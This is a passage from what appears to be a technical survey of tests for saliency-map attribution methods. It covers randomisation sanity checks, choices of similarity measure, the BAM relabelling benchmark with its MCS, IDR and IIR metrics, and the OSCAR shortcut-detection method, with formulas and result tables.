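In the second half of their argument, Binder and colleagues consider the randomised network. Partway through the cascade, it consists of trained lower layers $\phi$ and random upper layers $g$, so its output is $g(\phi(x))$. If changing a pixel does not affect $\phi(x)$, it does not affect the output either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful method must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation, so the two maps must agree there.

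This can raise the similarity a great deal. Suppose that the lower layers respond to only 40% of the pixels, and that the scores of those pixels before and after randomisation are unrelated. The formula given earlier for the black background of MNIST digits, with $p = 0.4$, then gives a rank correlation of about 0.92 with absolute values, even though the method is not at fault.

Binder and colleagues looked for this pattern in VGG-16. They kept the trained weights up to layer 12, replaced the rest with five different sets of random ones, and computed LRP maps. The outline of a fish, a person's fingers and a golf flagstick stood out both before and after randomisation, while a lake, skin and grass had low scores. When they explained the activations of layer 12 directly, without the upper layers, the same uniform surfaces already had low scores.

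In a photograph, most pixels have at least some effect on the lower layers, so Binder and colleagues add a second theorem about activations that are merely small. Take a neuron with random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Let $n_L$ of its inputs be large and $n_S$ be small, with every large input at least $K$ times as big as any small one. If the large inputs make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

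$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

For equal numbers of large and small inputs and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. With ten times as many small inputs as large ones, it is about 10%. Strong activations are therefore likely to keep dominating the output after the layers above them are randomised. The theorem covers only a single neuron, and Binder and colleagues use the VGG-16 maps to suggest that whole networks behave similarly.

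Skip connections preserve even more. In a residual network, or ResNet, these connections copy the input of a block of layers and add it to the block's output. Randomising a layer inside the block damages only one of the two paths. If the layers above are approximated by a linear function, the output splits into two parts,

$$\hat f(x; \theta) = U(x; \theta) + V(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the random weights and $V$ does not depend on them. For any attribution method whose maps add up in the same way, the map of $V$ stays constant.

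Binder and colleagues confirmed that this happens in ResNet-34. After they randomised a single layer, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. When the layer was near the top, the LRP map barely changed. The contribution through the skip connection was practically the same as before, while the weaker contribution through the random layer changed a lot. Since the network's output had largely survived, a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

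These arguments are convincing for partly randomised networks, but less so once the cascade has randomised every layer. No trained layers then remain to preserve anything, yet Guided Backpropagation maps still looked the same in the 2018 tests. Random convolutional layers also respond to edges, which would justify some similarity, but hardly a map virtually indistinguishable from the original.

*Playing the network backward* suggests where the dependence on the weights gets lost. The paper treats attribution as a probability distribution over paths from the class score back to the pixels, and the map as the total arriving at each pixel. Randomising a vision transformer changed the distribution over paths about as much as possible, by a distance close to that measured for completely random networks. With signs ignored, the map still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original. Different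 calculations can therefore add up to similar maps, although the paper still counts the similarity as a failure of the map.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should show only whether randomisation affects the map at all. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient, and require the map to change "substantially". Binder and colleagues' results undermine the requirement for substantial change, because nobody has calculated how much a faithful map of a given network should change.

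### Repairs to the test

To repair the test, Binder and colleagues suggest either leaving out features that the unrandomised layers do not use, or subtracting whatever passes through the skip connections before comparing maps. Both repairs would need tailoring to each architecture, so the test would lose its generality.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed two more general versions of the test. These versions also randomise layers from the bottom up, so that no trained lower layers feed the random ones. Changing the order alone made SSIM fall faster on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, although accuracy fell to chance after the first random layer in either order. It also noticeably changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected by randomisation from the top down. But the ranking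 of the methods hardly changed.

To reduce noise, their smooth version of the test averages every method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. This made the two networks' maps much more similar for Gradient and SmoothGrad, and barely affected Guided Backpropagation. The result supports the claim that noise had improved the gradient methods' scores. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise that can be averaged away therefore accounts for only a small part of the differences between methods.

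The efficient version drops the comparison of maps altogether. It assumes that a fully random network should produce a more disorderly map, and measures disorder by entropy. The experimenter sorts the scores of a map $e$ into 100 bins, finds the share $p_i$ of scores in each bin, and computes

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The test result is the relative increase from the trained network's map $e$ to the random network's map $\hat e$:

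$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

By this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result. Random attributions ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked even lower.

The efficient version avoids rewarding noise, but it misses changes in where the scores are in the image, because the entropy of a histogram does not depend on their position. If randomisation moved every high score from the bird to the sky and changed nothing else, the result would be zero, the same as for an unchanged map.

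Hedström and colleagues also graded the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give stable results when the experimenter disturbs the inputs or weights slightly, and different results when the disturbance is severe. They compared the three versions in 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of attribution methods, and one of the new versions scored highest every time. The margin varied widely, with the efficient version scoring 0.740 and the original 0.600 in one MNIST comparison, but 0.651 and 0.650 in one on VGG-16. Hedström and colleagues note that not all the differences are statistically significant.

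Their overall finding fits Binder and colleagues' advice. Every method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomisation, so all pass the yes-or-no test.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the test to a weather-forecasting model and also compares the random models with one another. The experimenters randomised all the weights five times, using different random numbers each time, and computed Integrated Gradients maps for each version. The trained model's maps were always less similar to the random models' maps than the random models' maps were to one another. Random models of the same design have something in common, so the similarity between their maps provides a baseline for judging whether training changes the map more than a new set of random numbers does.

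### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may represent the image reasonably well, in which case a faithful map of that network could highlight the digit. A faithful map of the trained network would highlight the digit too, so the two maps would be similar even though the method is faithful. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect with ImageNet photographs, which often have one centred object that determines the label.

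They express the problem as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Its variables are the task $T$, the image $X$, the choice $N$ between a trained and a random network, and the map $H$. The image and the network both affect the map, so arrows run from $X$ and $N$ to $H$. The task determines which images there are and what the trained network learns, so arrows also run from $T$ to $X$ and $N$. This creates a second route between network and map, $N \leftarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow H$, which does not reflect how the network influences the map.

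The standard remedy is to compare the maps separately for each task and average the results. If $N_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $N'$ is a random one, the effect of training on the map of image $x$ is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(H(x; N_t) - H(x; N')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case in which each image has a single natural task. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to use only one, because the same image can belong to many tasks.

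The causal language fits the test loosely. An experimenter computes both maps on the same image, which already blocks the route through $X$. It is therefore more accurate to say that the size of the effect depends on the task than that the task confounds it. Still, a small difference on one task doesn't show that the difference would be small on others.

### Three tasks on which Guided Backpropagation passes

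Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which a trained and a random network should give visibly different maps. They tested the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation because one had passed the 2018 test and the other had failed it.

For the first task, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability one half and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones, which it did perfectly. On whole digits, this network's Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network. The method had earlier failed on the same kind of images, and only the task had changed.

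For the second task, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. Like Yang and Kim in 2019, they used two sets of labels for the same images, training one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both networks were right 99% of the time. Both attribution methods highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and neither network's maps looked like those of a network with random weights.

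For the third, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side in random order, such as an espresso and a baboon. One picture came from a first group of five classes and the other from a second group, and the label was the class of the picture from the first group. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. Its maps then highlighted only the espresso. The maps of a random network, and of the ResNet-18 before fine-tuning, highlighted both pictures.

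The evidence is example images for two attribution methods, without similarity scores. The third task also gives a weaker guarantee than the other two about what the network uses, because the network gets almost a quarter of the pairs wrong. Still, the differences are clear, and they rule out the strongest interpretation of the 2018 result, that Guided Backpropagation maps do not depend on the model at all.

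They do not rule out the defect that Sixt and colleagues described. Training on a new task can change the lower layers as well as the upper ones, and the changes in the lower layers alone could explain the new maps. Guided Backpropagation could therefore pass all three tasks even if its maps barely depend on the upper layers or on which class the user asks about.

Yona and Greenfeld's revised test is also very easy to pass. One task with clearly different maps is usually enough to make the average difference non-zero, so hardly any method besides an edge detector would fail. They acknowledge this and doubt that the test can distinguish between existing methods. They suggest instead comparing methods on individual artificial tasks for which the experimenter knows the right map.

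### The choice of similarity measure

The test's result can also depend on how the experimenter measures similarity. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho rewrite a trained network as the difference between two networks without negative weights and apply LRP to the result, a method they call SplitLRP. To test it, they randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps by three measures. The table gives their results for four versions of SplitLRP and some established methods.

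| Method | Correlation of edge directions | Rank correlation, with signs | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

SplitLRP and Deconvolution fail almost completely when measured by rank correlation, because the randomisation barely changed the order of the pixels. When measured by SSIM, however, both respond more strongly than DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. An experimenter who reported only one measure could therefore find SplitLRP either more or less sensitive to the weights than Integrated Gradients, depending on which measure they chose.

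Such a split is possible because SSIM takes account of brightness and contrast, while rank correlation considers only the order of the scores. Suppose that one map is an exact copy of the other with every score multiplied by $c$. The rank correlation is then 1 for any positive $c$. If the small constants are negligible, SSIM is

$$\left(\frac{2c}{1+c^2}\right)^2$$

which is about 0.48 for $c = 0.4$. Rescaling both maps beforehand would remove this particular difference, but not an uneven stretching of the scores that preserves their order. In either case, the second map ranks the pixels exactly as the first did, and a user would learn nothing new about which pixels matter more.

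The rank correlation is therefore the better guide, and Zimmermann and Loho also conclude that SplitLRP is largely insensitive to the randomised layers. They attribute this to the non-negative weights, which make the backward signal grow so large that changes in the last layers have little effect. Sixt and colleagues' argument implies that problems would arise in this kind of network. Binder and colleagues' point about preserved features is a partial defence, because all the lower layers of VGG-16 kept their trained weights, but it doesn't imply that the order of the pixels must stay the same.

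The opposite disagreement occurs in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which describes an image classifier that produces its own maps. After randomisation, the rank correlation between image patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped with the original top tenth by 10.9%, where chance would give 10%. But the maps' cosine similarity to the originals was 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative scores, because both consist mostly of similar positive numbers. Integrated Gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.628, so on that measure alone it would have looked far more sensitive to the weights.

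## Same images, two sets of labels: Yang and Kim, 2019

A relabelling test compares attribution maps from two networks that learned the same images under two different, equally valid sets of labels. For example, a picture of a dog in a bamboo forest could be labelled "dog" or "bamboo forest". A network that names objects needs the dog and a network that names scenes does not, so a faithful attribution method should score the dog's pixels higher for the first network. Relabelling lets an experimenter predict where the map should change and in which direction, whereas shuffled labels or random weights only let them predict that it should change. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced BAM, a set of images, networks and metrics based on this idea.

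### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim took objects from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects, and pasted them into scenes from MiniPlaces, a collection of photographs of places. They used ten classes of object, such as backpack, bird and dog, and ten classes of scene, such as bedroom, corn field and bamboo forest. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images, for a total of 100,000. Each object is between a third and half the size of the scene and is placed at random. Yang and Kim left out scenes that already contained any of the ten kinds of object, so a pasted dog is the only dog in the image. Their software, PyPI's *BAM*, sets aside 10,000 images for validation and includes a mask of the object's pixels for each.

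They then trained two copies of ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, one on the object labels (the object network) and the other on the scene labels (the scene network). Both copies started from the same ImageNet-trained weights, and training adjusted every layer.

Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the objects don't help the scene network predict the scene label. To check that the network doesn't use them, Yang and Kim removed the objects from the test images. They also did the reverse, keeping the objects and painting the scenes grey.

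| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Guessing would give 10%. Each network therefore depends entirely on one part of the picture and does slightly better without the other part. The shuffled-label test lacks this kind of evidence, which shows what the networks use without relying on any attribution map.

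### Ten networks and one dog

Yang and Kim also wanted networks that depend on an object to different degrees, so they trained ten more to name scenes, each on 10,000 images. In the first network's training images, every bamboo forest has a dog in it and no other scene does. In the second's, two of the ten scene classes have dogs, and so on until all ten have them. A dog is enough to identify the scene in the first set, but it becomes less useful as more classes have dogs, and is no help in the last.

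Yang and Kim removed the dog from test pictures of bamboo forests to see how much each network's accuracy depended on it. The table gives the accuracy on these pictures in per cent.

| Scene classes with dogs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the dog | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Without the dog | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
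| Drop | 19 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 14 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Yang and Kim say that the drop generally decreases as dogs become more common, but the decrease looks more sudden than gradual. Removing the dog causes a drop of 14 to 21 points when six or fewer classes have dogs, and almost no drop when more classes have them.

The removal check is necessary because a network may not use a feature even if it is very informative in the training data. For the network with dogs in nine classes, only one scene class in the training data has no dogs, so a missing dog identifies that class perfectly. If the network had learned this rule, removing the dog from a bamboo forest image should have made it choose the wrong class, but its accuracy stayed at 93%.

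### Three metrics

All three of Yang and Kim's metrics start from the average attribution in a region. They ignore negative scores, cap the highest ones at the 99th percentile and rescale each map $e$ to run from 0 to 1. For a network $f$, an image $x$ and a region $c$, the region's attribution is

$$g_c(f,x) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, e_i(f,x)}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for pixels inside the region and 0 elsewhere. Averaging $g_c$ over all the images that the network classifies correctly gives $G_c(f)$. Leaving out the other images keeps the network's mistakes from counting against the attribution method.

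One could simply require $G_c$ to be low when the region is the object and the network is the scene network. But a method that gave every pixel a zero would then be perfect. The model contrast score (MCS) avoids this by subtracting the region's attribution in a network that doesn't need it from its attribution in one that does:

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_{\text{needs}}) - G_c(f_{\text{does not}})$$

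An invented six-pixel picture shows how the score works. The object covers pixels 1 and 2, and the numbers are rescaled attributions from two methods, A and B.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Object average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, object network | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A, scene network | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B, object network | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
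| B, scene network | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The MCS is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for method A and 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for method B. The two methods would have looked equally good if tested on the object network alone.

The input dependence rate (IDR) uses only the scene network and compares two images, one with the object and one without. It is the share of image pairs in which the region gets a lower attribution when the object is there:

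$$\mathrm{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,g_c(f, x_n^{\text{with}}) < g_c(f, x_n^{\text{without}})\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The reasoning is that the object hides scenery the network could have used. Maps scored on randomly chosen regions get about 50%.

The input independence rate (IIR) applies to any network and needs no pasted data set. The experimenter takes an image $x$ and searches for a patch $\delta$ that leaves the network's class scores almost unchanged, even though the patch itself is large and easy to see. The search minimises

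$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert - \eta\,\lVert\delta\rVert + R$$

where $\eta$ is 0.01 and $R$ keeps the patch looking natural and in its place. Yang and Kim start from the pixels of a dog, and the result still looks like a dog. In their example, the patch moves the vector of class scores by 0.2, compared with a total length of 31.9. The IIR is the share of images in which the region's attribution changes by less than a threshold $t$:

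$$\mathrm{IIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{|g_c(f,x_n+\delta_n) - g_c(f,x_n)|}{g_c(f,x_n)} < t\right]$$

Yang and Kim set $t$ to 10% after looking at maps and judging when a difference became clearly visible. They acknowledge that the right threshold depends on who uses the maps.

### TCAV, a method without maps

Yang and Kim tested TCAV as well as the usual attribution methods. TCAV measures the importance of a concept, such as stripes, and produces no saliency map. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), and Been Kim also co-created BAM.

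A user of TCAV first collects images that show the concept and a second set of random images. The network processes both sets, and the user records the activations of one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, $v$, represents the concept in that layer. For an image $x$ with activations $a(x)$, the sensitivity of the class score $S$ to the concept is the slope in that direction:

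$$s(x) = \nabla S\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $s(x)$ is positive. Any two sets of images will produce some direction, even if they have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

For BAM, Yang and Kim used 100 images with dogs and 100 scenes without objects to find the dog direction for TCAV. They computed a TCAV score for each of several layers and averaged the scores from the layers that passed the significance test. IDR and IIR compare single images, so they do not apply to TCAV.

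### Contrast between networks

TCAV had the highest MCS, followed closely by Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad came next and scored higher than the plain gradient that it averages. The ranking hardly depended on the size or position of the objects.

The ten dog networks gave a similar ranking. Yang and Kim computed an MCS for each of them against the network trained with dogs in every class, and correlated these scores with the drops in accuracy. TCAV had the highest correlation, and Grad-CAM was again a close second. The other methods' attributions changed much less from one network to the next. Those from Guided Backpropagation changed least, and the edges of the dog stayed visible in its maps even when all the scenes had dogs.

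The correlation test is easy to pass because of the step in the accuracy figures. Even a score that fell by equal amounts from the first network to the last would have a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy drops. A high correlation therefore shows that a method responds to how common dogs are, but it is little evidence that the method identifies the point at which the networks stop relying on them.

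TCAV's first place also deserves some caution, because its score counts the images with a positive slope, however small, while the other methods' scores average pixels. Discarding layers that fail the significance test could also distort the comparison. In the scene network, a layer on which the dog has no effect is likely to fail the test, so the average leaves out the layers that describe the network best.

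*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) reports a more direct problem, using images made in the same way. In one experiment, an object appeared in 60% of the bathroom images used for training and 40% of the shower images. The object had only a small causal effect on the classifier's output, but TCAV rated it as highly important. According to the paper, TCAV should overestimate a concept's importance whenever the concept correlates strongly with the label. BAM's two main networks cannot reveal this fault because objects and scenes are uncorrelated in their training images.

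### Contrast between images

Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on both IDR and IIR. On IIR, most of the other methods changed the region's attribution by more than 10% in over 80% of the images. Maps from Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM clearly highlighted a dog that made no difference to the output.

The plain gradient therefore scores well on both input metrics and poorly on MCS. Yang and Kim conclude that users should choose a metric that suits their task. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a framework for comparing saliency methods, also treats sensitivity to the input, the label and the model as separate properties, and notes that methods often do well on one and badly on another.

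IDR assumes that the object matters less to the scene network than the scenery behind it, which holds for most images but not all. When Yang and Kim removed the object, the network became more confident in 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly. Its confidence stayed roughly the same in the other 13.3%, so there is no evidence that the assumption holds for those images. If a faithful method were right on the 86.7% and split evenly on the rest, its IDR would be about 93%, so small differences near the top of the scale mean little.

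IIR has a more serious weakness, because it treats any patch that leaves the output unchanged as one that the network ignores. The search may find a patch whose effects cancel. Take a linear model in which the region has two pixels with weights 1 and −1 and values 2 and 1, so they contribute 2 and −1 to the output. A patch that adds 3 to both pixels changes the contributions to 5 and −4, and the total is still 1. Gradient times input gives all four contributions correctly. But once negative scores are set to zero, the region's average rises from 1 to 2.5, so the method fails by a wide margin. The gradient is 1 and −1 with or without the patch, so it passes automatically.

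Yang and Kim draw the opposite lesson, arguing that highlighting a dog misleads people if the model's output is the same without the dog. They say this casts doubt on the common practice of multiplying attributions by the input. That is a fair point about how people read maps. But as a test of faithfulness, IIR favours methods that depend little on pixel values, and it would be more convincing if the scores kept their signs.

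### One mask, two right answers

Unlike a network that has memorised shuffled labels, both of Yang and Kim's networks perform a sensible task well, and the removal checks show which large region each one relies on. An attribution method can therefore fail because its maps change in the wrong direction or don't change enough. Maps of random numbers pass the shuffled-label test, but their expected MCS is zero because noise gives the object the same average attribution for both networks.

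The design also improves on a localisation test, because the same mask is the right answer for the object network but wrong for the scene network. A method that always outlines the most striking thing in the picture would do well on a localisation test with the object network, but would get no credit on MCS.

*Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* (2021) uses the BAM images for a localisation test in both directions, where a method must highlight the object when the network has learned object labels and the scene when it has learned scene labels. This test would catch a method that returned a blank map for the scene network. Such a method could still get a high MCS, because the score only requires the object's attribution to be low for that network. Yang and Kim deliberately measure only false positives, meaning unimportant features with high scores, so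 a method can do well on their metrics and still fail to highlight the scenery that the scene network needs.

### How much contrast is enough

A higher MCS is supposed to be better, but the removal checks establish only that the object matters more to one network than to the other, not how large the difference in attributions should be. To reach the maximum of 1, every pixel of the dog would have to score 1 for the object network and 0 for the scene network. The object network's map would then highlight the whole dog evenly, which would be inaccurate for a network that recognises dogs by their heads.

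Averaging over the region makes this worse. Suppose the object network relies on a tenth of the dog's pixels. A map that gives those pixels 1 and the rest 0 has a region average of 0.1, while a blurry map that gives the whole dog 0.7 has an average of 0.7. The blurry map therefore gets a higher MCS, unless the map for the scene network is also bright over the dog.

Rescaling each map separately can also produce a nonzero MCS when the dog's raw scores are the same for both networks. Suppose the dog's two pixels have raw scores of 2 and 1 for both networks, but the strongest pixel in the scenery scores 4 for the object network and 20 for the scene network. After rescaling, the dog's average is 0.375 for the object network and 0.075 for the scene network, so the MCS is 0.3.

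Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, found evidence that these choices affect the ranking. They built a larger version of BAM with 53 object classes, 100 scene classes and more than 2.6 million training images. Many of the objects in MSCOCO were unrecognisable fragments, so they kept only those that a separate object detector could identify. They trained ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on both sets of labels and published the region averages behind each MCS.

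For ResNet-50, Grad-CAM gave the object an average of 0.754 in the object network and 0.261 in the scene network. The gradient gave it 0.090 and 0.019. Grad-CAM has a much larger difference between the networks, but the gradient has a larger ratio. The table shows both measures for all five methods. Contrastive excitation backpropagation passes a signal backwards from a class and subtracts the signal for everything that is not that class.

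| Method | MCS, ResNet-50 | Quotient, ResNet-50 | MCS, VGG-16 | Quotient, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 2.9 | 0.320 | 3.8 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.268 | 11.7 | 0.231 | 8.7 |
| Gradient | 0.071 | 4.7 | 0.088 | 5.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.046 | 2.6 | 0.048 | 2.5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.024 | 1.9 | 0.051 | 6.7 |

Li and colleagues call Grad-CAM's lead unfair, because its maps have higher scores everywhere. They propose a measure that compares the object's share of the whole map between the two networks. Their printed formula subtracts a term from itself, so the second term must be a misprint for the scene network's share. On this measure, Grad-CAM came last for ResNet-50, with 0.205 against 0.310 for the gradient, and second for VGG-16. Grad-CAM's grid has 7 by 7 cells in ResNet-50 and 14 by 14 in VGG-16, and on the coarser grid much of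 the attribution spills over the edge of the object.

The results for IDR partly agree with Yang and Kim's. Converted to their scale, where higher is better, the gradient's scores were above 99% on both networks. But Grad-CAM scored 91% on ResNet-50 and about 80% on VGG-16, where Guided Backpropagation reached 97%. Li and colleagues also saw the ranking change when they changed the training settings of the same network, and they doubt that a ranking from pasted images applies to other data.

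Yang and Kim acknowledge that a method that does well on their images may not do well on real photographs. They defend BAM as an easy test, because a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones. This argument is reasonable for large failures, such as a map that is the same for both networks. It doesn't help choose between Grad-CAM and the gradient, because their ranking depends on whether one subtracts or divides. Objects and backgrounds also tend to occur together in ordinary photographs, which therefore lack the clean separation that the relabelling test needs.

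### Guided Backpropagation again

Guided Backpropagation hardly distinguished between Yang and Kim's networks, but it highlighted the right shape for each network when Yona and Greenfeld relabelled their digits. The results disagree partly because the two studies measured the difference in different ways. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, whereas MCS measures how much the average over a whole object changes. Guided Backpropagation mostly highlights thin edges, so its averages are small to begin with.

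The result also depends on the network. On Li and colleagues' ResNet-50, Guided Backpropagation comes last whether one subtracts or divides, so Yang and Kim's verdict on it does not depend on that choice. On VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation's average over the object is almost seven times as high in the object network as in the scene network, a larger ratio than the gradient's. Yona and Greenfeld's digit networks were simple convolutional networks, which are closer to VGG-16, and this might explain why their maps differed. But it doesn't explain their experiment with pairs of photographs, which used a ResNet-18 and also gave clearly different maps.

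The images differ too. A digit and a rectangle on a black background have few edges, and a network can easily ignore one of them. A picture of a dog pasted into a forest has edges within the dog, around it and behind it. All this suggests that Guided Backpropagation does respond to what a network has learned, but that the response is weak in some networks and easily hidden by the edges the method draws regardless of what the network has learned.

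### A watermark in place of a dog

In *Feature salience*, a more recent paper, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) varied how often one image feature appeared in each class and got much worse results. They trained networks to tell 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In another, it appeared on half of each, and in a third it did not appear at all.

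Networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. Clark and colleagues then put the watermark on test images and divided the average attribution in its area by the average over the whole image. They tried Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Deconvolution and two versions of LRP.

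The watermark stood out in the maps of every network, including those trained without it. Its presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the attribution ratio, while whether the network had learned to associate it with dogs explained 3% or less. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, and the watermark got much less attribution when the encoding gave bright pixels small values. Methods that multiply by the input would presumably show the same effect with black digits on white.

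This is strong evidence against using these five methods to discover that a network relies on a watermark, since the maps would show one either way, but it is weaker evidence that the maps are false. A watermark may well affect a network trained without watermarks, and those networks did perform slightly worse on watermarked images. Clark and colleagues also point out that a good network may use an uninformative watermark to work out what lies beneath it. Even in the first version of the data, the networks depended only partly on the watermark, so a faithful method would show less contrast here than in BAM. The experiment did not include the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, the two methods that did best on Yang and Kim's input metrics.

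### Three networks for finding shortcuts

Other researchers have used the BAM images for different purposes. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), for example, lists them among the data for research on representations that treat groups fairly. A method for auditing medical classifiers also uses the idea of comparing networks with different labels.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called OSCAR. It tests the network and assumes that the attribution method is reliable. A network that should detect fluid around the lungs might instead recognise the patient's sex, if most of the men in its training data have the condition and most of the women don't. A doctor can't easily spot this in a map, because the signs of sex in an X-ray may be invisible to people.

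OSCAR compares the suspect network with two others. The baseline network learns the same diagnosis from sex-balanced images, and the attribute network learns to predict sex from those same images. These two networks form a relabelling pair like Yang and Kim's, although Achara and colleagues do not cite BAM.

The experimenter divides each test image into regions, averages the attributions in each region and ranks the regions. The median rank of each region over all the test images gives one profile per network. If $r$ stands for the correlation between two profiles, and $T$, $A$ and $B$ for the suspect, attribute and baseline networks, the main result is the partial correlation

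$$\rho = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}$$

This measures how much the suspect network agrees with the attribute network beyond what both share with the baseline. Suppose all three networks rely mainly on the middle of the image, so that $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are both 0.7 and $r_{TA}$ is 0.5. The partial correlation is then only 0.02, so the agreement between the suspect and attribute networks is not evidence of a shortcut.

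Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on networks in which they had planted a shortcut. They trained networks to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs of faces, of which only 25 showed blond men and 25 showed women who were not blond. They did the same with chest X-rays and, less evenly, with brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. The partial correlations with Grad-CAM maps were as follows.

| Data | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
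|---|---|---|
| Faces, hair colour and gender | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| Chest X-rays, fluid and sex | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Brain scans, Alzheimer's disease and sex | 0.89 | not tested |

The ranges cover different ways of dividing the images. When the researchers added more of the rare combinations to the training data, the correlation fell to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces. This is indirect evidence for Grad-CAM, since its maps changed when the features useful for predicting the training labels changed. A simple classifier could read the person's sex from the baseline network's internal activations almost as well as from the suspect network's, so the maps showed a difference that was barely visible in this test of the activations.

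A correlation between maps doesn't prove that the suspect network uses the regions they share. Achara and colleagues tested whether it does by turning down the regions that OSCAR linked to gender and turning up those it linked to hair, just before the network's final step. For ResNet-50 on faces, accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they made the same adjustments in the wrong places, it averaged 21.1%, so the location mattered. The gain for Inception v3 was smaller, from 17.2% to 38.0%.

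On chest X-rays, the adjustment raised the worst group's accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet-50 and lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% for Inception v3. Achara and colleagues suggest that the fluid is in a different place in each patient, so a single map for the whole data set cannot pick out the right regions.

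## A language model and its distilled copy: Ding and Koehn, 2021

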